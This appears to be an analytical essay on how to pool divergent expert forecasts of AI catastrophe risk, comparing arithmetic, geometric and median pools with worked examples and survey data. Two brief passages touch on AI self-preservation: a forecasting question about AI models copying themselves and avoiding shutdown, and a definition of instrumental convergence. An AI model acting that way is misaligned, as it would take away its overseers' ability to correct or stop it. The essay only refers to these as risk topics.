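Now suppose everyone started with the same odds of catastrophe, $o_0$, and then saw evidence that nobody else has seen. If forecaster $i$'s evidence has a likelihood ratio of $L_i$, that forecaster reports odds of $o_i=o_0L_i$. If the pieces of evidence are also independent of each other, both in worlds with a catastrophe and in worlds without one, their likelihood ratios multiply:

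$$o=o_0\,L_1L_2\cdots L_n=\frac{o_1o_2\cdots o_n}{o_0^{\,n-1}}$$

In other words, the evidence adds up on the log-odds scale. For the pair at 10% and 0.1%, the combined odds are 1/8,991 divided by the prior odds, so the answer depends entirely on where the two forecasters started:

| Shared prior | Evidence behind the 10% | Evidence behind the 0.1% | Combined probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | none | 111 to 1 against catastrophe | 0.1% |
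| 1% | 11 to 1 for catastrophe | 10 to 1 against | 1.1% |
| 0.1% | 111 to 1 for catastrophe | none | 10% |

In the top row, the person who says 10% has learned nothing, so the pooled estimate should be the other person's. In the bottom row, the other person has learned nothing, so it should be 10%. The same two reports therefore support pooled estimates that differ by a factor of 100.

The geometric pool of 1.04% is close to the middle row, but only because of the prior. Write $\ell$ for log-odds. The correct answer adds up everyone's evidence, while the geometric pool takes the average of it:

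$$\ell=\ell_0+\sum_i(\ell_i-\ell_0),\qquad \ell_G=\ell_0+\frac1n\sum_i(\ell_i-\ell_0)$$

The geometric pool is right only if the evidence sums to zero, which means the shared prior already equaled that pool. For this pair of estimates, the prior would have to be 1.04%. The arithmetic pool can also be right by coincidence, if the prior was about 0.21%.

Even unanimous estimates can be misleading. If two people started at 10% and each found separate evidence that lowered their estimate to 1%, the combined probability is about 0.09%, but both pools and the median give 1%. This gap may partly explain why Satopää and colleagues improved their geopolitical forecasts by pushing the pooled probabilities further toward 0 or 1.

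The geometric pool does suit a group whose members all have the same evidence but misjudge its strength by random amounts. If their errors are independent and equally likely to go either way on the log-odds scale, they tend to cancel in a large group. This is probably the best defense of using the pool for AI, where most of the evidence is public. But if people's errors depend on their camp, the average will depend on how many people from each camp took part.

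### Two reports of 50% that imply certainty

Ord gives an example in which none of these formulas works. Someone deals a Jack, a Queen and a King to players A, B and C, and the highest card wins. A and B each look at their own card and privately tell you the probability that C will win. Both say 50%. Either would have said 0% if they held the King, so C must have it and is certain to win.

Both pools and the median give 50%. The shared-prior formula does a little better, at 67%. C's chance of winning was 1 in 3 before anyone looked, so the prior odds were 1/2, and two reports at even odds combine to odds of 2. This is still wrong because the evidence isn't independent. If C doesn't have the King and A doesn't either, B must.

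The two reports are far more informative together than separately. Hearing only A's answer lowers the expected Brier penalty from 0.222 to 0.167, and hearing B's as well lowers it to zero. The second answer reduces the penalty three times as much as the first, although the players are in identical positions. Forecasting researcher Jaime Sevilla later pointed to a condition proposed by Neyman that excludes such cases by requiring each additional forecast to add less than the one before. He considers the condition reasonable and often met in practice.

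Ord's broader point is that a list of probabilities doesn't determine the right combined answer, because that also depends on how people arrived at their numbers. For example, if two people who know nothing about a coin both say 50%, the combined answer is 50%.

### What full Bayesian updating permits

A full Bayesian would update on other people's reports as on any other evidence. In *Support for Geometric Pooling*, Baccelli and Stewart (2023) ask when a pooling rule gives the same result as this updating. They start from an impossibility result by Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera (1995), who showed that when people share a prior and differ only in their evidence, an arithmetic pool that gives everyone some weight can't match full updating, except in trivial cases.

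A short argument shows why. Let $q$ be the correct probability given both people's reports, and let $E$ stand for an average over all the situations that could arise. In the situations where person $i$ reports $p_i$, the average of $q$ must be $p_i$, because otherwise that person's report would be biased. It follows that $E[(q-p_i)^2]=E[q^2]-E[p_i^2]$. If $q$ always equaled the weighted average $w_1p_1+w_2p_2$, then $E[q^2]$ would equal $w_1E[p_1^2]+w_2E[p_2^2]$, and so

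$$w_1E[(q-p_1)^2]+w_2E[(q-p_2)^2]=0$$

Squares can't be negative, so both terms are zero and the two people never disagree. Less formally, someone with both people's evidence should on the whole give more extreme estimates than either person does, and an average can't be more extreme than both of the estimates being averaged.

This means that someone who defends the arithmetic pool for AI risk can't also say that the forecasters differ only in what they have learned. It doesn't refute the mixture argument, in which people start from different models instead of a shared prior.

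Geometric pooling can match full updating, as Baccelli and Stewart prove, provided that each person's evidence works by ruling out possible states of the world and never rules out the true one. Everyone must also report a probability for every state. The card game shows how this works. Ask A and B who holds the King, instead of whether C will win:

| Who holds the King | A's report | B's report | Arithmetic pool | Geometric pool |
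|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| B | 50% | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| C | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Geometric pooling assigns zero probability to any outcome that even one player gives zero. This is usually a flaw, but here each player knows that the outcomes they give zero are impossible, so ruling them out produces the correct answer.

This result is hard to apply to p(doom). If the only two outcomes are catastrophe and no catastrophe, evidence of this kind either settles the question or leaves the prior unchanged, so reports of 10% and 0.1% could never arise. Forecasters would have to report probabilities for a much longer list of possible futures. Pettigrew and Weisberg object that someone who has told you their probability for every state has in effect told you their evidence, which you could use directly. They add that other rules also give the right answer in these cases,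 including one based on the harmonic mean.

They also show what happens when people pool their opinions about an unknown chance. Suppose two people with the same prior each watch 100 different tosses of a coin, and one sees 70 heads while the other sees 30. Together they saw 100 heads in 200 tosses, but pooling their opinions about the coin's bias geometrically gives the same result as seeing 50 heads in 100. The proportion of heads is right, but the pool keeps only half of the evidence, just as the geometric pool above keeps only $1/n$ of the total.

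Another problem arises when people have different priors, because the geometric pool then averages the priors as well as the evidence. You might instead want to keep your own prior and learn only what others have found out. As Baccelli and Stewart note, the game theorist Robert Aumann argued in 1976 that reconciling people's probabilities makes sense as an indirect exchange of information, but not if their priors differ innately.

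### Hedgehogs and foxes

Sevilla once argued for averaging log-odds in general, but moved to a compromise after discussing the question with Ord. He now suggests averaging the probabilities of "hedgehogs", who each reason from a single, radically different set of assumptions, and averaging the log-odds of "foxes", who have already weighed everything, including each other's arguments.

He called his own argument for the foxes a poor one, and said the discussion had left him much less confident in the geometric pool even for them. He said the ideal alternative is to treat the reports as evidence and calculate the probability of the event given all of them. But that requires knowing how likely these exact answers would be if a catastrophe were coming, and how likely if it weren't, which nobody knows for AI.

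A simple example gives a reason to doubt the rule for foxes. Suppose two forecasters have models that put the risk at 10% and 0.1%, and each gives 90% weight to their own model and 10% to the other's. They report 9.01% and 1.09%. The arithmetic pool is still 5.05%, but the geometric pool rises from 1.04% to 3.2%, although the models and the evidence are unchanged. If the mixture model was right before the forecasters hedged, it is still right afterwards, so hedging alone is no reason to switch to log-odds.

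Unequal hedging is a reason to adjust the weights. If only the low forecaster hedges, the reports are 10% and 1.09%, and the arithmetic pool of 5.5% now gives the high model 55% of the weight.

### Eight weeks of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* offers the most direct evidence on whether the estimates reflect rival worldviews or separate evidence. In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues brought together 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI. They wanted skeptics who had earlier put the chance of extinction below 1% and concerned participants whom they expected to put it above 10%. Participants read, debated online and talked one-on-one with opponents. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

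If the two groups had shared a prior and differed only in their evidence, exchanging that evidence should have brought their estimates closer together. It mostly didn't, and it hadn't in the earlier tournament either. The concerned median fell from 25% to 20%, and the skeptical median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them cited the growing public and political response to AI that spring, not their opponents' arguments. Both sides could summarize the other's case well, so simple misunderstanding is an unlikely explanation for the remaining gap.

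The participants also looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and narrow the gap. The best one asked whether METR or a similar group would conclude that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For the median pair of opponents, learning the answer should on average narrow the gap from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points.

That effect is small partly because someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising that estimate above 1%, which limits how many percentage points a skeptic can expect to move. The answers about economic growth are stronger evidence of rival models. When asked what it would mean if the world economy grew by more than 15% in a single year before 2070, ten participants said the risk would be higher, eight said it would be lower and four saw no difference.

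Two members of the concerned group would have drawn opposite conclusions from rapid growth. Vincent (a pseudonym) thought it would reveal very powerful AI and raise the risk from about 30% to 60%. Stella thought it would show that people can control such systems, so her figure would fall from about 10% to 1%. Rapid growth would therefore widen their disagreement from about 20 percentage points to about 59. The shared-prior formula can't account for this because it requires a likelihood ratio that everyone would accept once they saw the evidence.

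The groups also trusted different people. The median concerned participant would find it quite informative if alignment researchers (who work on making AI pursue the goals people intend) changed their minds by 2030, but the median skeptic would learn nothing from it. Rosenberg and colleagues trace this difference to deeper assumptions. Skeptics expect the world to change slowly and distrust long theoretical arguments, while the concerned group reasons from the many species that died out after a more intelligent one arrived.

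But the groups disagree much less about whether AI will eventually do severe harm than about how soon and how completely:

| Question | Concerned median | Skeptical median | Arithmetic pool of the two | Geometric pool of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 10.1% | 1.7% |
| AI kills over 60% of people within five years, by 2100 | 32% | 1% | 16.5% | 6.5% |
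| Extinction or other severe harm by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 21.3% | 17.4% |
| Extinction or other severe harm within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 35% | 34.8% |

Severe harm here includes the loss of half the population or very low well-being. The skeptics placed most of their 30% probability after 2100. Their median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the concerned group. The difference in worldviews behind the top row therefore seems to be largely about how fast change will come and how hard it would be to kill everyone. The bottom row doesn't require a choice of pooling rule.

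### Mechanisms, facts and familiarity

Public debate shows a similar pattern. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used language models to break down the arguments about AI that guests made on the Lex Fridman podcast and compare 7,526 contradictory pairs about existential risk. About 40% of the root disagreements concerned causes and 26% forecasts, while only 19% concerned current facts and 11% values. LeCun and Yampolskiy, whose estimates are at opposite ends of the published range, agree about the present state of the technology but disagree about whether AI will advance gradually enough for safety work to keep up and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

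This favors the rival-models account, though not conclusively. One guest could know a relevant fact that the other never mentions, and a method that looks for contradictions would miss it. The study also counts 70 causal mechanisms behind the optimistic and pessimistic conclusions. Many of them could operate at the same time, which fits poorly with the assumption that exactly one model is right.

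*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), however, suggests that some skepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research, which would mean that concerned experts have evidence the others lack. In its survey of 111 AI experts, 63% had either never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation. Experts who knew the term better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated.

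But the link is weak. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity with the term accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. As in the AI Impacts survey, it is also unclear which causes which. When Field had respondents read a short text about AI, their opinions didn't change significantly. The skeptics in *Roots of Disagreement* had read much of the relevant material and still put the risk at 0.12%.

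McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, searched more systematically for evidence that could change people's minds. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about events that would shift their estimates of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100, and turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their estimate of that risk. The most informative question was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths by 2050 without an effective response. For these forecasters, its answer was on average 6.3% as informative as learning whether AI causes extinction. The figure for the third most informative question was only 1.7%.

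Even so, the questions resolving by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting platforms. Superforecasters learned most from questions about concrete harm, while experts also put a lot of weight on whether developers had succeeded in aligning AI. But every participant was either a highly concerned expert or a relatively skeptical superforecaster, so the study can't separate the effect of worldview from that of profession or forecasting skill.

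### Two clusters or one long spread

Field describes two worldviews among AI experts, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. The evidence is that people who agree with certain statements also tend to agree with certain others. For example, those who think future AI will have no goals of its own also tend to think that we can always turn it off. But a single scale from very relaxed to very worried, with most people somewhere in the middle, would produce the same correlations, so they don't justify sorting experts into two worldviews and averaging the two.

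Many people in the survey also don't fit either description. About 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, a "tool" belief, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about such risks, an "agent" belief. These add up to 120%, so if the same people rated both statements, at least a fifth of them agreed with both.

In *Roots of Disagreement*, the skeptical and concerned groups' final estimates nearly met, with the most worried skeptic at 2% and the least worried member of the concerned group at 2.4%. If any study shows two clusters, this one should, because the organizers recruited from opposite ends of the range of opinion. On the log-odds scale, the widest gap between neighboring answers is inside the skeptical group, between 0.0001% and 0.02%. About 40% of the variance in log-odds is within the two groups, nearly all of it among the skeptics. Rosenberg and colleagues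 warn that they were probably measuring many sets of views instead of two.

The 22 final answers have an arithmetic pool of about 12%, a geometric pool of 1.2% and a median of 2.2%. Arithmetic pooling doesn't require two clusters, because each person can count as a separate model with a weight of 1/22. But the choice of weights becomes harder to defend, since several people may be using nearly the same model.

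### Have the forecasters already hedged?

The mixture formula needs each answer to be conditional on one model, but some participants had mixed in other considerations. One skeptic admitted to "hedging up". Working through Carlsmith's steps had given them a figure about 100 times lower. Another doubled their estimate because most other people's were higher, citing the wisdom of crowds. A third saw about a 50% chance of wanting to raise their estimate within seven years, so they raised it tenfold immediately.

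These adjustments were tiny compared with what the other side's view would require. By the law of total probability, a person's overall estimate can't be lower than the weight they give the concerned worldview multiplied by the risk under that worldview. If that risk is 20%, then

$$w\le\frac{0.12\%}{20\%}=0.6\%$$

for the median skeptic. The two lowest skeptics, at 0.0001%, could give the concerned worldview at most a 1 in 200,000 chance of being right. Either they are extraordinarily confident after eight weeks of hearing the other case, or their numbers mostly describe their own model. The second explanation seems much more likely, and it makes them hedgehogs in Sevilla's sense, for whom he recommends averaging probabilities.

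High estimates give much less evidence about hedging. Someone who answers 20% might believe a single model that implies 20%, or might split their weight evenly between a model that implies 40% and one that implies almost nothing. Averaging the concerned group's answers as if each came from a single model could therefore understate the risk their models imply. This wouldn't distort the arithmetic pool unless the concerned group hedged more or less than the skeptics did.

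### What weight each worldview should get

With worldviews at 20% and 0.12%, moving 10 percentage points of weight to the concerned side raises the arithmetic pool by about 2 points. In a survey, the weights depend on who is invited. *Roots of Disagreement* had equal groups by design, which gives 10.1%. *Conditional Trees* interviewed 21 concerned experts and three skeptical superforecasters, and those proportions would give 17.5%. Safety researchers made up 9% of Field's respondents, and most of them came from the fellowship program that funded the survey. Counting only them as concerned would give 2%. Changing the mix of participants therefore changes the result about ninefold, with no new evidence about AI.

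Larger samples don't solve this. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which reports MIT's study of 272 experts, warns that people who volunteer for surveys about AI risk may be systematically more worried than other experts. It also notes that its participants are specialists in AI risk, not forecasters with a record of accuracy. If a hundred volunteers share a worldview, their estimates are better evidence of what that worldview implies than of whether it is right.

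Giving each worldview equal weight, however many people hold it, stops the result from depending on who was invited, but the choice of how to divide people into worldviews is also arbitrary. Splitting the concerned side into three worldviews, according to how they expect AI to cause a catastrophe, while leaving the skeptics as one would raise the pooled estimate from 10.1% to 15%.

It would be better to weight each worldview by how well it predicts observable events. The median concerned participant gave the METR question a 25% chance of a positive answer, and the median skeptic gave it 1%. If the answer is yes, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds in favor of the concerned worldview by 25. An observer who started with 50% on that worldview would move to 96%, and the pool would rise from 10% to 19% even if neither side changed its own estimate. If the answer is no, the concerned worldview's weight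 falls to 43% and the pool to 8.7%. So an outsider could still learn a lot about which side to believe from a question that would barely reduce the disagreement between them.

Judging the worldviews by their forecasts for 2030 assumes that the more accurate one is also the better guide to 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute expects most of the project's questions to resolve in 2030 but leaves open how much the results should change anyone's view of the long-run risk. A skeptic could be wrong about what AI systems can do by 2030 and still be right that killing everyone is extremely hard.

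## Rules that average in two steps

If opinion about AI divides into camps that each share a model, an obvious compromise is to average the log-odds within each camp and then average the camps' probabilities, because the case for each method applies at the step where it is used. This rule extends naturally from Sevilla's advice on hedgehogs and foxes.

### Log-odds within camps, probabilities between them

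Suppose three skeptics put the risk at 0.01%, 0.1% and 1%, and three concerned people put it at 10%, 50% and 90%. The skeptics' geometric pool is 0.1% and the concerned group's is 50%, so the two-step result is about 25%. The next table compares this result with the other combinations.

| Rule within camps | Rule between camps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Arithmetic | 25.2% |
| Geometric | Arithmetic | 25.05% |
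| Arithmetic | Geometric | 5.7% |
| Geometric | Geometric | 3.1% |

Because the camps are the same size, the top row is also the arithmetic pool of all six people, and the bottom row is their geometric pool. The compromise is barely a compromise between the two, because switching rules within the camps moves the 25.2% by less than 0.2 percentage points, while switching rules between them divides the result by at least four.

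The weights matter just as much. If the concerned camp gets 10% of the weight, the two-step result is 5.1%, and if it gets 90%, the result is 45%.

The boundary between the camps also affects the result. Suppose the analyst reclassifies the person at 10% as a skeptic. The skeptics' pool rises to 0.32%, but the concerned camp now has only the people at 50% and 90%, and its pool is 75%. With equal weight on each camp, the result rises to 37.7%, so moving one person to the less worried camp has raised the estimate by half. Weighting the camps by size avoids this and gives 25.2%, but then the result depends on how many people from each camp took part.

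The rule used within camps has so little effect here partly because the concerned camp's answers are symmetrical around 50%, so both pools give 50%. If that camp's answers were instead 2%, 10% and 90%, its arithmetic pool would be 34% and its geometric pool 21.5%. The two-step result would be 10.8%, compared with 17.2% for the plain average of all six people's answers.

It also matters whether most of the disagreement is between the camps or within them. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, most of it was between the two camps, so the average of their medians (10.1%) is close to the arithmetic pool of all the individual answers (12%). In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, most of it was within the camps, so the rule used to pool answers within each camp would have a large effect.

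### Pooling parameters first and averaging the outcome last

Ross Rheingans-Yoo proposed a different combination in the comments on *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Froolow's essay about chains of conditional steps. He wanted a figure that someone could bet on, and suggested getting it in four steps:

1. Pool the experts' estimates of each parameter geometrically. In Froolow's model, a parameter is the probability of one step in the chain.
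2. Treat each parameter as still uncertain, and work out the resulting distribution for the overall probability.
3. Take the arithmetic mean of that distribution.
4. Act on the mean.

Rheingans-Yoo's example has one parameter and three experts, who give odds of 1:1000, 1:100 and 1:10. The geometric pool is 1:100, or a probability of 0.99%. The base-10 log-odds are −3, −2 and −1, with a standard deviation of 0.816, or a factor of about 6.5 in either direction. He puts the mean of the resulting distribution at about 1.4%.

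That figure looks like a mistake. The lognormal formula, $e^{\mu+\sigma^2/2}$, requires the standard deviation in natural-log units, which is 1.88. Using 0.816 instead gives exactly 1.4%. The correct value gives 5.9%, or 3.9% if the log-odds are normally distributed.

A more serious difficulty is that the three answers don't determine how uncertain to be after pooling them. The factor of 6.5 measures how much the experts disagree, and someone has to decide what their disagreement implies about the true figure:

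| Assumption about the true figure | Standard deviation, as a factor | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|
| It equals the geometric pool | 1 | 0.99% |
| Each expert gives a noisy reading of it | 3.0 | 1.7% |
| It could be anywhere in the range of expert opinion | 6.5 | 3.9% |
| Exactly one of the three experts is right | | 3.4% |

The second row divides the standard deviation of the log-odds by $\sqrt{3}$, as a statistician would when averaging three independent measurements. With 300 experts divided evenly among the same three answers, that row's result would fall almost to 0.99%, because more measurements make the estimate of the true figure more precise. The third row's result would stay at 3.9%, because the experts would still disagree as much.

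The uncertainty remaining in step 2 therefore determines which of the two averages the result resembles. The procedure returns the geometric pool if there is none, but if the uncertainty is as wide as the disagreement, it returns something close to the arithmetic pool of 3.4%, and the geometric pooling in step 1 has almost no effect.

Pooling more than one parameter also requires deciding whether their uncertainties are independent. Suppose a catastrophe requires two steps, and each of the three experts gives the second step the same odds as the first. Multiplying the two geometric pools gives 0.0098%. The average probability of catastrophe is 0.12% if the expert who is right about each step is chosen separately, and 0.28% if the same expert is right about both.

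Froolow replied that he wasn't sure there was a principled reason to prefer either average for his synthetic forecasts. He thought the choice depended on whether they still resembled people's forecasts or had become more like possible outcomes. He objected more strongly to step 4, because acting on a mean ignores the shape of the distribution.

Rheingans-Yoo answered that the shape of a distribution means little until someone specifies what it is over. A 10% risk could be an even chance of 1% or 19%, or it could be a 10% chance of 99.1% and a 90% chance of 0.1%. Both descriptions can fit the same situation, depending on which uncertainty you imagine resolving first.

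He illustrated this with a survey in which a quarter of experts say there is almost no chance that safe AI is much harder to build than unsafe AI, and three quarters say it is almost certain. The difficulty might be a fixed fact, in which case safety work would achieve little whether safe AI is much harder to build or not. Or it might depend on who builds the AI, because rich developers can easily add a safety team and poor ones can't. Then influencing who builds it would be valuable. The survey answers would be the same in both cases. This seems right, and it weakens Froolow's claim that the spread of his synthetic forecasts should by itself change how funders spend their money.

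### Letting a fitted curve choose the spread

One could try to avoid choosing the spread by fitting a beta distribution to the answers, as a reader suggested in a comment on *My current best guess on how to aggregate forecasts*, a 2021 post by Sevilla. A beta distribution covers values between 0 and 1. Two numbers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, determine its shape, and its mean is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. The fit treats each person's probability as one observation and chooses the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that make the whole set of answers most likely.

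Sevilla worked out what this does to the pooled figure. Let $g$ be the geometric mean of the answers and $h$ the geometric mean of their complements, $1-p$. As long as $\alpha$ and $\beta$ aren't too small, the mean of the fitted curve is approximately

$$\frac{1-h}{(1-g)+(1-h)}$$

When the answers are small, $1-h$ is almost exactly their ordinary average and the denominator is close to 1, so the fitted mean is close to the arithmetic pool. For the three experts above, it is practically the same as that pool's 3.4%.

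Very low answers also have little effect on the mean, since they mainly make the curve steeper near zero. For the earlier group of five people, whose answers range from 0.01% to 90%, an exact fit has a mean of about 22%, and the arithmetic pool is 20.2%. Lowering the smallest answer to one in a billion reduces the fitted mean by only about 3 percentage points, while the geometric pool falls by a factor of ten. Sevilla became less enthusiastic about the method after seeing the same insensitivity in his own example.

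The curve's median, by contrast, is about 5% for the five people, which is between the two pools. In a test on 856 Metaculus questions, the fitted median was slightly less accurate than the geometric pool and more accurate than the arithmetic pool. The fitted mean was the least accurate of the four.

### Sevilla's flowchart

The main part of Sevilla's post is a flowchart for choosing a rule. He wrote it because readers of his earlier defense of the geometric pool wanted a more nuanced answer. The geometric pool is still the default, with several exceptions:

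- For models with mutually exclusive assumptions, average the probabilities. Sevilla's example is a forecast of when transformative AI will arrive, made once on the assumption that it will come from systems like today's language models and again on the assumption that it will come from emulated brains.
- If the data contain poorly calibrated outliers, remove them and use the geometric pool. If that isn't possible, use a rule that resists outliers, such as the median.
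- If a group's past pooled forecasts were underconfident, raise the pooled odds to a power greater than 1, choosing the power that would have worked best on that group's earlier questions.

He adds that the weights seem to matter much more than the rule, though he had no firm advice on how to set them. He also says he didn't know how to detect outliers.

Dropping the highest and lowest answers more than tripled Samotsvety's pooled forecast of a nuclear strike on London within a month. The seven answers ranged from one in 100 million to 1%. The group took the geometric mean of the remaining five, which is about 0.066%. The geometric mean of all seven was 0.020%, the median was 0.1%, and the arithmetic mean was 0.20%.

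A commenter questioned the line between models and people's considered views, since a person's judgment is also a kind of model and assumptions can be mutually exclusive to varying degrees. Sevilla tentatively replied that the choice of pooling rule should depend on how much the forecasters rely on different information. He thought averaging probabilities suits models that divide reality into mutually exclusive cases, and the geometric pool suits forecasts that mix information from independent sources. But independent evidence adds up on the log-odds scale, as the shared-prior formula showed, and the geometric pool only averages it.

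### Sevilla and Grilo on war and extinction

Grilo, who later analyzed the tournament's answers, asked Sevilla how to apply the chart to a difficult case. In *Can a war cause human extinction*, he had fitted many types of probability distribution to historical data on annual war deaths and used each to calculate the chance of a war that kills everyone. The distributions give fairly similar probabilities for wars of the sizes that have happened, but vastly different ones for wars far larger than any in the data. For the 100 best-fitting distributions, the median annual risk is about 1 in 16 trillion and the mean is 0.132%, about 20 billion times as high.

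Sevilla saw the intuitive case for the median but favored the mean because the models make mutually exclusive assumptions, since war deaths can't follow two different distributions at once. In his view, the high mean shows that most of the uncertainty comes from the possibility of a fat tail (very large wars being much less rare than most of the curves imply), and the priority should be to rule it out. He would report both numbers, partly to show how fragile the estimate is.

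Grilo accepted that the models are incompatible, but kept the median because he thought the mean gives far too little weight to low estimates. In his example, seven estimates fall tenfold at each step, from 10% to one in ten million. Their mean is 1.6% and their median is 0.01%. To get 1.6% from a geometric pool, you would have to discard the lowest four or five estimates. He also pointed to the median's better record on Metaculus, although ordinary Metaculus questions are poor evidence about events this rare.

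One commenter conceded that his own estimates, which Grilo had disputed, were probably too high. But he thought Grilo's figure was so tiny that something must have gone wrong, and suggested using the mean or the geometric mean instead. The geometric mean would be zero here, because at least half of the ten best-fitting distributions gave a risk of zero.

Sevilla has the better argument about the rule, but another of Grilo's findings is a good reason to doubt the 0.132%. Any distribution that puts the annual risk at 0.0122% or more also implies at least a 14.8% chance that a war which kills a tenth of humanity in a year would go on to kill everyone. Grilo considers that far too high. Distributions below 0.0122% can contribute at most 0.0122 percentage points to the mean, so the ones above it must supply more than 90% of the total. Someone who shares Grilo's doubt should give those higher distributions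 less weight and then take the mean, because switching to the median would also discard whatever remains of the fat-tail possibility.

### The flowchart applied to the tournament

The tournament's answers on extinction from AI by 2100 fit more than one branch of Sevilla's chart. Participants revised their forecasts over four months of discussion, so the answers look like considered views. Many probably also reflect incompatible worldviews. And the answers are so far apart that some participants must be badly calibrated, although nobody can show which ones.

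| Description of the answers | Rule | Pooled risk |
|---|---|---|
| Considered views | Geometric pool | 0.45% |
| Models with mutually exclusive assumptions | Arithmetic pool | 4.1% to 7.7% |
| Views that include outliers nobody can identify | Median | 1.0% |
| Views of an underconfident group | Geometric pool, with the odds raised to the power 1.5 | 0.03% |

Removing the highest and lowest answers, as Samotsvety did, would raise the geometric pool only to about 0.5%, so trimming doesn't resolve the choice.

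The last row is the hardest to justify. Sevilla found that raising the odds to a power of 1.5 improved pooled forecasts on recent Metaculus questions, but nobody knows whether the tournament's participants are underconfident about extinction. A power above 1 also pushes forecasts away from 50%, and 50% is a strange starting point for the probability of human extinction.

The other three rows all have some support, and they differ by a factor of at least nine. Sevilla also recommends publishing the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles and the number of forecasts alongside any pooled figure.

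## The pooled number in expected-value and cost-benefit decisions

Suppose you can take a sure payoff of 10, or a gamble that pays 500 with probability $p$ and nothing otherwise. One expert puts $p$ at 10% and another at 0.1%. With the arithmetic pool of 5.05%, the gamble has an expected value of 25.25 and is better than the sure 10. With the geometric pool of 1.04%, its expected value is 5.2 and the sure 10 is better. The two pools lead to opposite choices because the break-even probability, 2%, lies between them.

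Toby Ord, who devised the example, thinks the arithmetic pool gives the better advice. He then lowers the second expert's estimate to one in a billion. The arithmetic pool barely changes, but the geometric pool falls to about one in 95,000. A prize of 500,000 would have an expected value of only 5.3, so anyone relying on the geometric pool would refuse it, even though one expert puts the chance of winning at 10%. If the second expert's estimate is exactly zero, the geometric pool is also zero, and they would refuse a prize of any size.

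In another of Ord's examples, the lower estimate is one in 10 trillion. A commenter objected that two calibrated forecasters would almost never disagree that much, and that if someone were willing to bet heavily at such odds, their estimate would deserve a lot of weight. Ord answered that scientists often report such numbers straight from a calculation, without allowing for the chance that the calculation is wrong.

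Rheingans-Yoo makes the same case with a bet that wins $80 or loses $20, and so breaks even at a 20% chance of winning. The chance of winning is equally likely to be 1% or 49%. The arithmetic pool is 25%, which implies an average gain of $5. The geometric pool is about 9.0%, which implies an average loss of $11. (Rheingans-Yoo gives 9.85%, but that figure is the pooled odds, before conversion to a probability.) The arithmetic pool gives the right answer, because the bet loses $19 on average at 1% and gains $29 at 49%, which averages to a gain of $5.

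### Matching the average to the payoff

Both examples use the mixture model, in which exactly one of the estimates is right. Let $f(p)$ be the expected payoff of an action if the true probability is $p$, and let $w_i$ be the weight on estimate $p_i$. The expected payoff is then the weighted average of the $f(p_i)$. A single number $p^*$ can replace the whole list only if it leads to the same payoff:

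$$f(p^*)=\sum_i w_i f(p_i),\qquad p^*=f^{-1}\!\left(\sum_i w_i f(p_i)\right)$$

This works whenever $f$ only rises or only falls as $p$ increases. If the payoff is linear, as in Ord's gamble and the $80 bet, then $f(p)=a+bp$, the constants cancel, and $p^*$ is the arithmetic mean.

Ord also gives a case where the arithmetic mean fails. Two experts put an institution's annual chance of collapse at 10% and 0.1%, and the value of a decision is proportional to how long the institution lasts. At a constant annual risk of $p$, the expected lifespan is

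$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}k\,p\,(1-p)^{k-1}=\frac1p$$

The expected lifespan is 10 years according to one expert and 1,000 according to the other, for an average of 505. A lifespan of 505 years corresponds to an annual risk of 0.198%, the harmonic mean of the two experts' annual risk estimates. The arithmetic pool would imply a lifespan of 20 years, and the geometric pool 96.

Other questions about the same institution need other averages:

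| What the decision depends on | $f(p)$ | Average over the two experts | Matching annual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapse in the first year | $p$ | 5.05% | 5.05% |
| Survival for 50 years | $(1-p)^{50}$ | 47.8% | 1.46% |
| Expected lifespan | $1/p$ | 505 years | 0.198% |

No constant annual risk gives the right answer to all three, because each year the institution survives is evidence for the lower estimate. This is also why averaging annual risks distorted the tournament's figures for 2100.

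The geometric pool is the right average to use when the payoff is linear in log-odds, as it would be for a contractor who earned a fixed bonus for every tenfold cut in the odds of failure. Few, if any, decisions about human extinction seem to have this kind of payoff.

### Should a belief depend on its use?

Sevilla objected to choosing an average to suit the decision. In his view, treating everyone's reports as evidence would ideally give a single best guess, regardless of how it will be used. Someone who wants to be cautious can act as if the risk were higher, but should do so regardless of how they arrived at the estimate. He thinks the spread of the forecasts has a separate use, because it helps show how far new information might move the pooled figure.

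Ord would prefer to keep the whole distribution of estimates and calculate from that, because any single summary discards information that some decision will need. He and Sevilla still both accept the arithmetic mean for forecasters who reason from mutually exclusive assumptions. Sevilla also accepted another commenter's explanation that, in the institution example, a single annual rate leaves out what we would learn from each year of survival.

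For one catastrophe with one deadline, most of the dispute disappears. If the catastrophe has probability $P$, an action's expected value is

$$P\,U_{\text{catastrophe}}+(1-P)\,U_{\text{no catastrophe}}$$

This is linear in $P$ no matter how bad the catastrophe is or how risk-averse the decision-maker is. Under the mixture model, the arithmetic pool is therefore both the right belief and the right input to the decision. The other averages are relevant when the number is a rate that applies repeatedly.

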